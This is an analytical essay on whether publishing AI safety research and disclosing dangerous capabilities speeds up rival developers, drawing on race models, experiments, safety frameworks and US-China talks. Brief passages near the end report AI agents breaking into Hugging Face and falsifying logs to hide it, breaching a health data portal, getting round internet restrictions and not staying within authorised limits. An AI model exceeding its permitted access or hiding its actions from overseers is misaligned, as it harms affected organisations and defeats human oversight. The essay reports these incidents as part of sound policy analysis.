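A safety paper from an AI company usually explains how to copy the work, whereas a government's report on its biodefence laboratories tells rivals little about how to do so. Publishing safety research might therefore speed up even a rival that isn't frightened and doesn't care what the paper signals.

Published safety research could let rivals go faster in two ways. The first is spillover, in which a method meant to make a model safer also makes it more useful, which speeds up a rival's development and gives it a better product. The second is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. A rival that would have held a system back may deploy it sooner once someone else's research has made it safer.

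### Learning from human feedback

The best-known possible case of spillover from safety research is a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. It described a way to train a system towards goals that are hard to write down. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A program learned to predict those choices, and the researchers trained the robot until the program rated it highly. After about 900 choices, the robot could do a backflip. The researchers wanted to prevent accidents in which a powerful system pursues a badly specified goal.

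OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In early 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, that November, and other companies soon launched similar chatbots. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives learning from human feedback as an example of safety work that also improves performance.

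It's harder to say how much the 2017 paper sped anyone up. Without it, companies could have got part of the benefit by training models on examples of good answers, and they had commercial reasons to look for something better. Christiano argued in 2023 that the work had done little to speed up AI overall, and that holding it back would have led to a more sudden jump later. He was defending his own research, but the timing partly supports his claim. The rush to build chatbots began five years after the paper was published, once there was evidence in late 2022 that millions of people wanted one.

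### What safety scores measure

Spillover should be common if making a model safer mostly involves the same work as making it more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for signs of this in 26 chat models. They combined a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked whether models with higher scores also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 1 means the capability score and the safety benchmark rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the reverse order.

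| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Quality of conversation | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) written by people | −0.31 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied tracked capability closely. A company can raise its score on one of these by training a bigger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

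The study shows that more capable models get better safety scores, but it doesn't show that safety methods make models more capable, so it is weaker evidence of spillover than it may seem. Suppose a new method raises a model's truthfulness score from 60 to 70. A rival could use the method to build a better product if it taught the model more facts, but might gain much less if it taught the model to admit ignorance. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the method and compare how capable the two versions are.

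Later studies have made the picture less clear. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models use harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and capability. But it measured capability with a leaderboard that ranks models by which answers users prefer, and Ren and colleagues had treated the same leaderboard as a test of alignment (how well a model does what people want).

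Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that the correlation between a safety test and a test of general knowledge can depend on how the safety test is scored. They asked 20 models to judge whether recorded actions by AI agents were unsafe. The correlation was 0.71 when they gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe actions, but 0.16 when they gave credit only for recognising safe ones. The second figure had been 0.85 for the first nine models, so a small sample can be very misleading. The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

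Some spillover may be acceptable if the safety gain is larger. A paper that saves six months of safety work but brings dangerous systems two months closer leaves safety researchers four months better off. If it brings those systems eight months closer, they are two months worse off. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models a safety fund whose money partly leaks into capability research. The fund can tolerate more leakage when deployment is far off, and less when a lot of safety work remains. The paper suggests paying only for projects with a low measured correlation with capability, as in the safetywashing study. But that correlation describes a benchmark, so it could be a poor predictor of how much a particular project would help a rival.

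### When a safer method brings a launch forward

Risk compensation doesn't require the method to improve the product at all. Suppose a laggard has built a powerful system and must decide whether to deploy it. Deployment is worth 100 to the laggard if it goes well, a disaster would cost it 400, and waiting is worth 20. If the risk of disaster is *p*, deployment is worth

$$100(1-p) - 400p = 100 - 500p$$

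The laggard deploys if deployment is worth more than 20, which requires a risk below 16%. At a risk of 20%, deployment is worth nothing, so the laggard waits. If the leader then publishes a method that cuts the risk to 10%, deployment is worth 50. The laggard goes ahead, and the total risk rises from 0 to 10%.

Publication raises the risk in this example because it brings the danger of deploying below 16%, the threshold under which the laggard deploys instead of waiting. A method that cut that danger from 40% to 20% would change nothing, since the laggard would still wait. One that cut it from 14% to 7% would halve the risk, because the laggard would have deployed anyway.

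A laggard accepts more risk in a more hostile race. If it expects the leader to use a victory against it, waiting may be worth −20 instead of 20, and the laggard then deploys at any risk below 24%. It would have deployed at 20% risk without the published method, so publishing the same method halves the risk to 10%.

A higher risk of disaster can still be worth accepting if deployment brings large enough benefits. In the first case, publication makes the laggard 30 better off. If a disaster would also leave everyone else 400 worse off, a 10% risk leaves them 40 worse off on average, for a net loss of 10. If the method had cut the risk to 5%, the laggard would have gained 55 and everyone else would have lost 20. Gains and losses balance at a risk of about 9%, or higher if other people also benefit from the deployment.

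### A race between two states

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model this problem as a race between two states for a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state's knowledge grows at unpredictable times. In each period, a state can deploy the best version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The best version gives it a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it safely.

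The result depends heavily on enmity, the researchers' term for how bad it is to lose. In their example with an enmity of 0.3, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts a step ahead. If the best version carries a risk below about 17%, both states deploy it at once. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses a weaker version. Above 20%, both wait, and they use weaker versions only if the laggard catches up.

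The table shows the overall chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's formulas on the assumption that the states settle on the least dangerous stable outcome.

| Risk each time a state deploys its best version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |

Research that cut the risk of the best version from 25% to 15% would quadruple the overall risk if enmity between the two states were low. If enmity were high, it would cut the overall risk from 27% to 16%, because both states would already be using their best versions.

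The model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives conditions under which a laggard deploys a risky technology early. According to the paper's published summary, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up. One that is very hostile and not far behind deploys early, but the danger falls if it catches up, because it can then get the same performance more safely. So even a paper that helps a laggard catch up may reduce the risk.

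Stafford and colleagues suggest that it is sometimes better to share safety results only after the work has made a powerful weapon much safer, though they don't conclude that researchers should keep safety work secret. Researchers could also concentrate on a less powerful version, so that states have a safer alternative.

It's unclear how well this model fits AI companies. In the model, a disaster is worse for a state than losing the race, but a company might go bankrupt if it lost and would probably suffer only part of the harm from a disaster. Such a company may deploy early whatever anyone publishes, so a published safety method would mostly reduce the risk. A company with a secure business and a reputation to protect has more reason to wait, so the same paper could lead it to deploy.

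### Protection from the least careful developer

The main reason to publish safety research is that a disaster at one company could harm everyone. Suppose five companies each deploy a powerful system. Four run a 1% risk of disaster, and the fifth, which is careless, runs a 10% risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 13.5%.

If one of the careful companies discovers a method that cuts any system's risk by 60% and keeps it secret, the overall risk falls only to 13.0%. If the careless company also gets the method, its own risk drops to 4% and the overall risk falls below 8%. Risk compensation may offset some of this reduction. But even if the careless company responded by deploying two such systems instead of one, the overall risk would be about 11%, still lower than if the method had stayed secret.

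Governments have shared safety technology with enemies when both sides wanted to avoid an accident. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons.

Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Wang and colleagues examined a test of unsafe actions that has a public scoring rule. They showed that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. A company that relied on a secret version of this test might not have noticed the flaw.

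*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, similarly argues that outsiders can't properly check an owner's safety claims about a system if they can use it only for a short time and can't see inside it. Openness may even slow a rival down if it exposes flaws in a method that the rival was about to rely on.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out of the race

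Sharing might also give a laggard a reason not to compete. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states researching AI, with one ahead. Research costs money and sometimes causes accidents that harm both. The leader can offer a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader passes on an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. The laggard gets technology that the leader has already tested, the leader can be sure of finishing first, and there are fewer accidents because only one state is experimenting. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

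The deal may work only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. In one high-stakes example, it works when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to keep sharing. When ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any deal.

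Stafford and Trager find that sharing discoveries can persuade a laggard to stop racing when payments would fail. The laggard would foresee that the leader, once far enough ahead, would have no reason to keep paying. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, which gives the leader a reason to honour the deal. Stafford and Trager compare this arrangement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, and nine have done so. But critics worry that civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

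In this model, sharing dissuades a rival from competing, but the model supports private exchange more than publication. The leader shares discoveries only with a laggard that has stopped competing, and it can withhold later discoveries if the laggard starts again. A published paper reaches every rival, including those that never promised to stop. The model also concerns technology in general and leaves out spending on safety. A company could imitate part of the deal by publishing regularly and threatening to stop, but the threat would work only if rivals valued its future papers more than their own research.

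### What a rival could do without the paper

A paper can speed up a rival only if the rival can use its contents and doesn't already know them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, conclude that publication makes the most difference to actors in this position, which they call a Goldilocks zone.

Suppose a top laboratory could certainly use a new method but has a 90% chance of discovering it independently. Publishing the method then has a 10% chance of helping that laboratory. The chance is also about 10% for a small start-up that would almost never discover the method but has only a 10% chance of being able to use it. For a middling company with an 80% chance of being able to use the method and a 40% chance of discovering it, the chance is 48%. A leader that publishes may therefore help its closest rival only a little and middling companies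 much more.

Which rivals benefit also depends on what is published. The top laboratory may need only the idea, since it can write the code itself. Releasing the code helps less skilled groups, and releasing a trained model helps those that can't afford the computing power to train one.

Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly interested in deliberate misuse. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its full GPT-2 language model because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Two master's students soon built and published their own version to show that delaying was futile. Other researchers released similar models immediately, arguing that defenders needed to study them.

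That argument came from computer security, where it often holds. A software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that defenders against AI misuse can respond so easily. Criminals have used a cloned voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and nobody can send out a fix that stops people from trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research that could be misused does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

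The balance may be more favourable for safety research. An appendix to the paper extends the argument to people who cause harm through carelessness, and a careless rival is unusual because it both creates the danger and can apply the fix. A criminal has no use for a method that makes an AI system refuse to help with fraud, but a careless company may adopt it if doing so takes little money or effort. The risk is that the company adopts only the part that improves its product.

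Companies sometimes justify publishing a result by saying that someone else will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every laboratory could use it, and suggest that researchers ask what they would want the whole field to do. By 2026 nobody had settled whether the newest AI systems help attackers or defenders more. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that no public benchmark measures this for systems that carry out research on their own.

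### Alignment methods, interpretability results and verification tools

Alignment methods probably help a rival most, because it can apply them directly to a product. They also work for whoever owns the model. *Position* (2026) warns that governments could use alignment methods for censorship, but it opposes halting the research because badly aligned systems can also do serious harm. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that more money for current alignment techniques may make AI systems less likely to act against their owners, but more useful to owners who want to do harm.

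Interpretability research studies how a model produces its answers, for example by finding which internal signals make it refuse a request. Rivals usually have to do more work to benefit from it. The *Pigouvian Matchmaker* paper calls it dual-use, because understanding a model can help people improve it as well as control it. In 2022 a team led from Stanford designed a language model called H3, partly by using test tasks from interpretability research on how models recall earlier text. The research spilled over into model design, but this isn't an example of a rival pulling ahead, because H3 didn't replace the standard design. Ren and colleagues left interpretability out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks.

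Verification tools let one party check another's claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Bucknall and colleagues think these tools are one of the safer subjects for rival countries to work on together, because checking a claim about a system needn't reveal how to build a better one. They also count shared safety procedures among the safer subjects. They consider joint testing of models more difficult, partly because tests for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make chemical weapons, can expose national secrets.

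| Output | What a rival can use | Most likely harm from publication |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment method | A way to make its own model more obedient and often more useful | Faster product development or an earlier launch |
| Interpretability result | Clues about why a model works or fails | Better model designs, usually after further research |
| Verification tool | A way to check others' claims and prove its own | Leaks about hardware or security, or hidden flaws that help cheats |

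Verification tools carry their own security risks. Inspectors at a data centre might learn about its security as well as its computing power, and a rival that helps to write the software could hide a flaw that lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying people who find flaws, so publication would help protect against cheating. A good verification tool might slow a race by letting rivals confirm that everyone is keeping to an agreed limit.

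These rankings describe typical cases, and individual results can differ. An alignment method that makes a model slower and more cautious may be no use to a competitor, and a single interpretability result could lead to a much cheaper way of training models.

### What companies publish and withhold

AI companies have no common rule about which safety results to publish, and most say little about how they decide. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would share its safety research but generally not publish work that advanced capability. That rule is easy to apply to a verification tool but hard to apply to work such as learning from human feedback, which is safety research and also advances capability.

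A company can also withhold information for both competitive and safety reasons. OpenAI gave both in 2023 when it declined to reveal GPT-4's size or how it had trained the model. Since 2024 it has hidden the full written reasoning of its reasoning models, citing competitive advantage among its reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Such a delay keeps most of the benefits of publication but reduces what a close rival gains, since six months is a long time in this industry.

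Governments have begun to require some disclosure. Since January 2026, a California law has required large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report on new frontier models when they release them. Developers may remove trade secrets and do not have to explain how they train their models, which limits what rivals can use.

*Autonomous Research Agents* finds that developers of AI research systems increasingly publish code and demonstrate what the systems can do, but that outside safety checks remain incomplete and often depend on the developer's permission. Publishing in this way may give rivals most of what they could use while giving the public little of the protection that openness is supposed to bring.

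### Missing evidence of acceleration

Nobody has shown that a published safety paper caused a particular rival to build or launch an AI system sooner. The strongest case is learning from human feedback, which rivals clearly used and which improved their products. But to measure how much time they saved, researchers would need to know when those companies would have found the method, or a good substitute, on their own.

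There is even less evidence for risk compensation. The models show that it could happen, and at what level of risk, but real companies don't publish the level of risk at which they would launch. An outsider who sees a company adopt a rival's safety method and launch a month later can't tell whether the method prompted the launch or only made a planned launch safer. Internal launch reviews from before and after the paper's publication could help show which it was. It would be good evidence if an earlier review had rejected the system because of a specific danger and a later one approved it because the published method had reduced that danger.

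The benefits of publication are also hard to measure. Nobody knows how many accidents published safety methods have prevented at careless companies, or how many of those companies read the papers and ignored them.

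## How AI rivals respond to disclosed dangers and visible restraint

When an AI company reports that its new model can break into well-defended computers, rivals learn roughly how far ahead the company is and how much danger it sees, but little about how to build such a model. A company that pauses training also shows how it means to behave. How rivals respond depends largely on how close they think the race is and whether they expect others to hold back too.

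### Knowing who is ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by luck, but it chooses its level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 minus its enmity if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity again measures how bad it is to lose.

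The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The range of capability is the largest lead one team can have over the other. A range of 2 means that this lead is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
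| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they then have little reason to think that cutting corners will decide it. But AI companies know a lot about their own models, so the practical choice is between the last two columns, and neither is always safer.

When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead takes precautions of 0.3 if enmity is 1, but 0.6 if enmity is 0.5. Openness is therefore dangerous when rivals are close in capability and enmity is high. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the most risk, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak.

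In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises the chance of winning. A state whose capability minus precautions is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

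Rivals take fewer risks when disclosure shows that they are far apart, because the laggard sees little point in taking them and the leader can be careful and still stay ahead. If they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the main example, where enmity is 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with past races. The United States learned from Sputnik that it was narrowly behind and rushed to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty were known to be far behind the nuclear powers and mostly didn't try to catch up. South Africa hid its nuclear bombs and no race followed. The South African case is weak evidence because the main rivals the researchers have in mind, the superpowers, already had thousands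 of warheads and no reason to race a country with six.

It's hard to say how decisive a small lead is in AI. The researchers expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But a slightly better model hasn't so far put other companies out of the race, which suggests that small leads don't yet matter much. The researchers also warn that a race is more dangerous if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too, because neither side's precautions then protect it fully and both have less reason to take them. This warning applies more clearly to AI, since nearly all AI companies release their models, whether or not they are ahead.

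### Holding back together

In both of these models, each side chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the other does next. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety work advances at a steady speed *g*, where 1 is the fastest a firm can develop its AI. Firms that *race* develop at full speed, while firms that *pace* develop at speed *g*, so their AI never gets ahead of safety work. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could strike at any time.

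A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own AI improves and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's does, so if both race, profits grow at α − β. Suppose the risk of disaster, or hazard, is a constant λ per year whenever AI is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at a rate *r*. If the two firms start level with each other and with safety, the value of a firm for each dollar it now earns per year is

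$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If α − β is 4% a year and safety work advances at half of full speed, pacing is better once the hazard reaches 2% a year. If safety work advances at three quarters of full speed, a hazard of 1% a year is enough.

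A firm loses more by slowing down alone. Suppose α is 10%, β is 6% and *g* is 0.5. A leader that slows to half speed while its rival races gives up half of its own 10%, or 5% a year, and the rival's progress continues to reduce its profits. A firm that is level with a racing rival doesn't reduce the danger by slowing, because the rival's AI creates it anyway. Racing therefore remains stable until the hazard exceeds 5%.

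When the hazard is between 2% and 5%, either pacing or racing can last, because each firm has reason to do what it expects the other to do. With a hazard of 3% and a discount rate of 10%, each firm is worth 12.5 times its yearly profit if both pace and 11.1 times if both race, but neither can bring about the better outcome alone.

Published safety research could push firms towards pacing or racing. If it speeds up safety work, firms give up less by pacing development to match, and pacing becomes easier to sustain. If it only makes running ahead of safety less dangerous, it favours racing, which is much the same problem as risk compensation.

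Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that keeps its newest models internal can race in secret and have a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. In the example with a 3% hazard, firms can sustain pacing if models stay hidden for at most about 4.8 years. With a hazard of 2.2%, just above the threshold, the limit falls to about ten months. If growth, hazard and discounting were all ten times as fast, the limits would be about six months and one month. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting in outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models.

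This seems to contradict the finding that openness can make a close race more dangerous, but the models differ in what a rival can do with the information. If each side chooses only once, learning that the race is close only gives it a reason to cut corners. If both can respond over time, each can also use the information to check that the other is holding back. Reports on unreleased AI models probably do the most good when rivals already have some agreement about pace, and the most harm when nobody expects restraint.

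In the model, a leader that slows down first can't tell initially whether its restraint has failed, because even a laggard that will eventually pace races until it has caught up. In one example, a leader paces until its rival catches up, finds that the rival keeps racing, and starts racing again. It ends up only 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies. But profits in the model change gradually, and nobody wins the race outright. A government that thought a one-year lead could decide the balance of power would have more reason to cheat.

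### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a 100-point prize.

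Unsafe choices raised the chance that the winner would suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. A player who always chose unsafe development faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved that risk. Players could see each other's past choices, earnings, risk and progress.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people took more or fewer risks when the maximum was 10%.

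The main findings come from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a player who had just played safe and would otherwise have chosen unsafe development half the time, this implies choosing it about 65% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind would raise the same 50% to about 57%. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effect was slightly negative.

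Even the copying effect is uncertain. In the preregistered analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, it was less than half as large and just missed significance (p = 0.057). If the effect is real, it matters for visible restraint because a player whose opponent had been safe was more likely to be safe too. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when a rival's accident would hurt them as well.

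### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that named dangerous capabilities, set out the safeguards each would require, and promised to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish their own frameworks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance.

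The companies had reasons to act other than their rivals' restraint, although restraint seemed to be spreading from one to the next. The British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and the Seoul summit gave signatories a deadline. Publishing a framework also cost a company little, and in Quek's experiments on signalling, described earlier, low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones.

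The frameworks changed some behaviour. Large American developers now routinely test new models for dangerous capabilities and publish many of the results. Promises to stop proved weaker. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and Semafor and Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

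That exception makes sense because a company without a lead loses ground by pausing alone and removes little of the danger, since its rivals' models remain. If the other companies had made and kept an equally strict pledge, Anthropic would have had less reason to abandon its own. But a company that simply wanted to keep selling better models could give the same explanation, so the decision is only moderate evidence that rivals' behaviour caused it.

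### Reports of dangerous hacking skills

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could start fixing the flaws. OpenAI later did something similar with GPT-6 Astra. In August it said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, and on 1 September it confirmed that the model had. Two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

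OpenAI therefore limited access much as Anthropic had, but it didn't stop developing models with these skills. It had launched its first model at the "High" level of cyber risk in February, only seven months before it reached "Critical". OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic's caution. Its December 2023 framework already set levels of cyber risk and called for stronger safeguards at the higher ones, so it might have restricted Astra even if Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos.

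A report about a dangerous capability can also encourage rivals by showing them what is possible. Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and a competitor that reads about Mythos learns that current methods can produce a model that hacks at an expert level. The report may lead the competitor both to build such a model sooner and to restrict access to it.

The response in China is harder to trace. Chinese developers kept releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including a new one from Xiaomi in September 2026. They had been doing this for years, so the releases aren't a reaction to Mythos or Astra. The releases show that American restrictions on access didn't persuade Chinese companies to stop releasing models openly, although companies have less reason to restrict less capable models.

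Accidents may have influenced governments more than test results did. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the agents falsified logs to hide their activity, and Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that such a break-in is a likely reason for the US or China to alert the other.

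### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling on the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators whatever its rivals did.

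Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several other American AI companies soon voiced support. The table compares what each side said with what it did around the same time, based on press reports and company announcements.

| Who | What they said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a slower pace | Launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators | Paused training of its latest models and shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
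| Google | Demis Hassabis voiced support | Announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first |
| xAI | Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" | Signed a voluntary accord |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary | Had delayed a model over safety and security concerns |
| US government | Donald Trump said the country would not be putting on brakes | Arranged the voluntary accord |

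Companies matched one another's promises after Amodei's essay, but they mostly slowed down when their own systems went wrong. OpenAI made the largest change, though probably not in response to the essay. It had already paused some training in August, weeks before the essay appeared. It stopped one training run after an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, and then paused more widely. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Meta's delay also came from concerns about its own model.

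Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 before Amodei published his essay, so the model doesn't prove that the company was insincere. How fast it develops its next model would be a better test. Rivals may still doubt its motives, because a slowdown that preserves the current ranking benefits whoever is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

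All five companies in the table and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. The promise to admit evaluators could matter more, because evaluators who can see unreleased models and report their findings to rivals would shorten the time a company can race in secret.

### What the US-China dialogue had produced

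On 25 September, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. The United States used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange by November, while China used "AI" and said "in November".

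Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents, while continuing to compete. But VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent didn't say whether the line was working. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither country had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

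Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a friendly meeting amid new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By the start of December, the two governments had matched each other's promises, but there was little public evidence that either had changed its behaviour.

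Triolo told VOA that before a channel could work, each government would need a system that makes its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Neither country has to slow down to report accidents, which probably explains why they could agree on a channel while still fighting over chips. Sharing testing methods might affect the pace more. If it speeds up safety work in both countries, it lowers the cost of pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The channel could also help prevent an attack if it lets one government explain that a break-in was an accident before the other retaliates.

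### Sabotage and the protection of data centres

Governments, unlike AI companies, might attack a rival's facilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no great power would let a rival gain decisive dominance through AI. A threatened state would first sabotage the rival's training runs with cyberattacks, and could bomb its data centres if that failed. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and believe the threat could deter any country from seeking dominance. To reduce deaths if data centres are attacked, they suggest building them far from cities.

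Critics, including analysts at RAND, question the analogy with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country may not be able to tell when a rival's AI project has become a bid for dominance. Nuclear deterrence also threatens retaliation after an attack, while sabotage would have to happen before the rival achieved dominance, based on a guess. A rival could move its work to other data centres, so sabotage might only delay it. Bombing a nuclear power's data centre could also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

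If the theory is right, a country that visibly protects its data centres creates the same problem as one that builds a missile shield. Suppose a laggard thinks the leader has a 30% chance of achieving dominance, and the laggard would lose 100 if that happened. Its expected loss is 30. Sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping the leader but would bring retaliation that adds a loss of 12. This lowers the laggard's total expected loss to 18, so it attacks. If better protection cuts sabotage's chance of success to 30%, attacking would raise the expected loss to 33, so the laggard refrains.

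The protection has deterred an attack, but the laggard still expects to lose 30, so it has good reason to compete harder. It also has reason to attack while the protection is unfinished. A leader that wanted to avoid both reactions would have to guard the buildings and also reassure the laggard about how it meant to use its AI.

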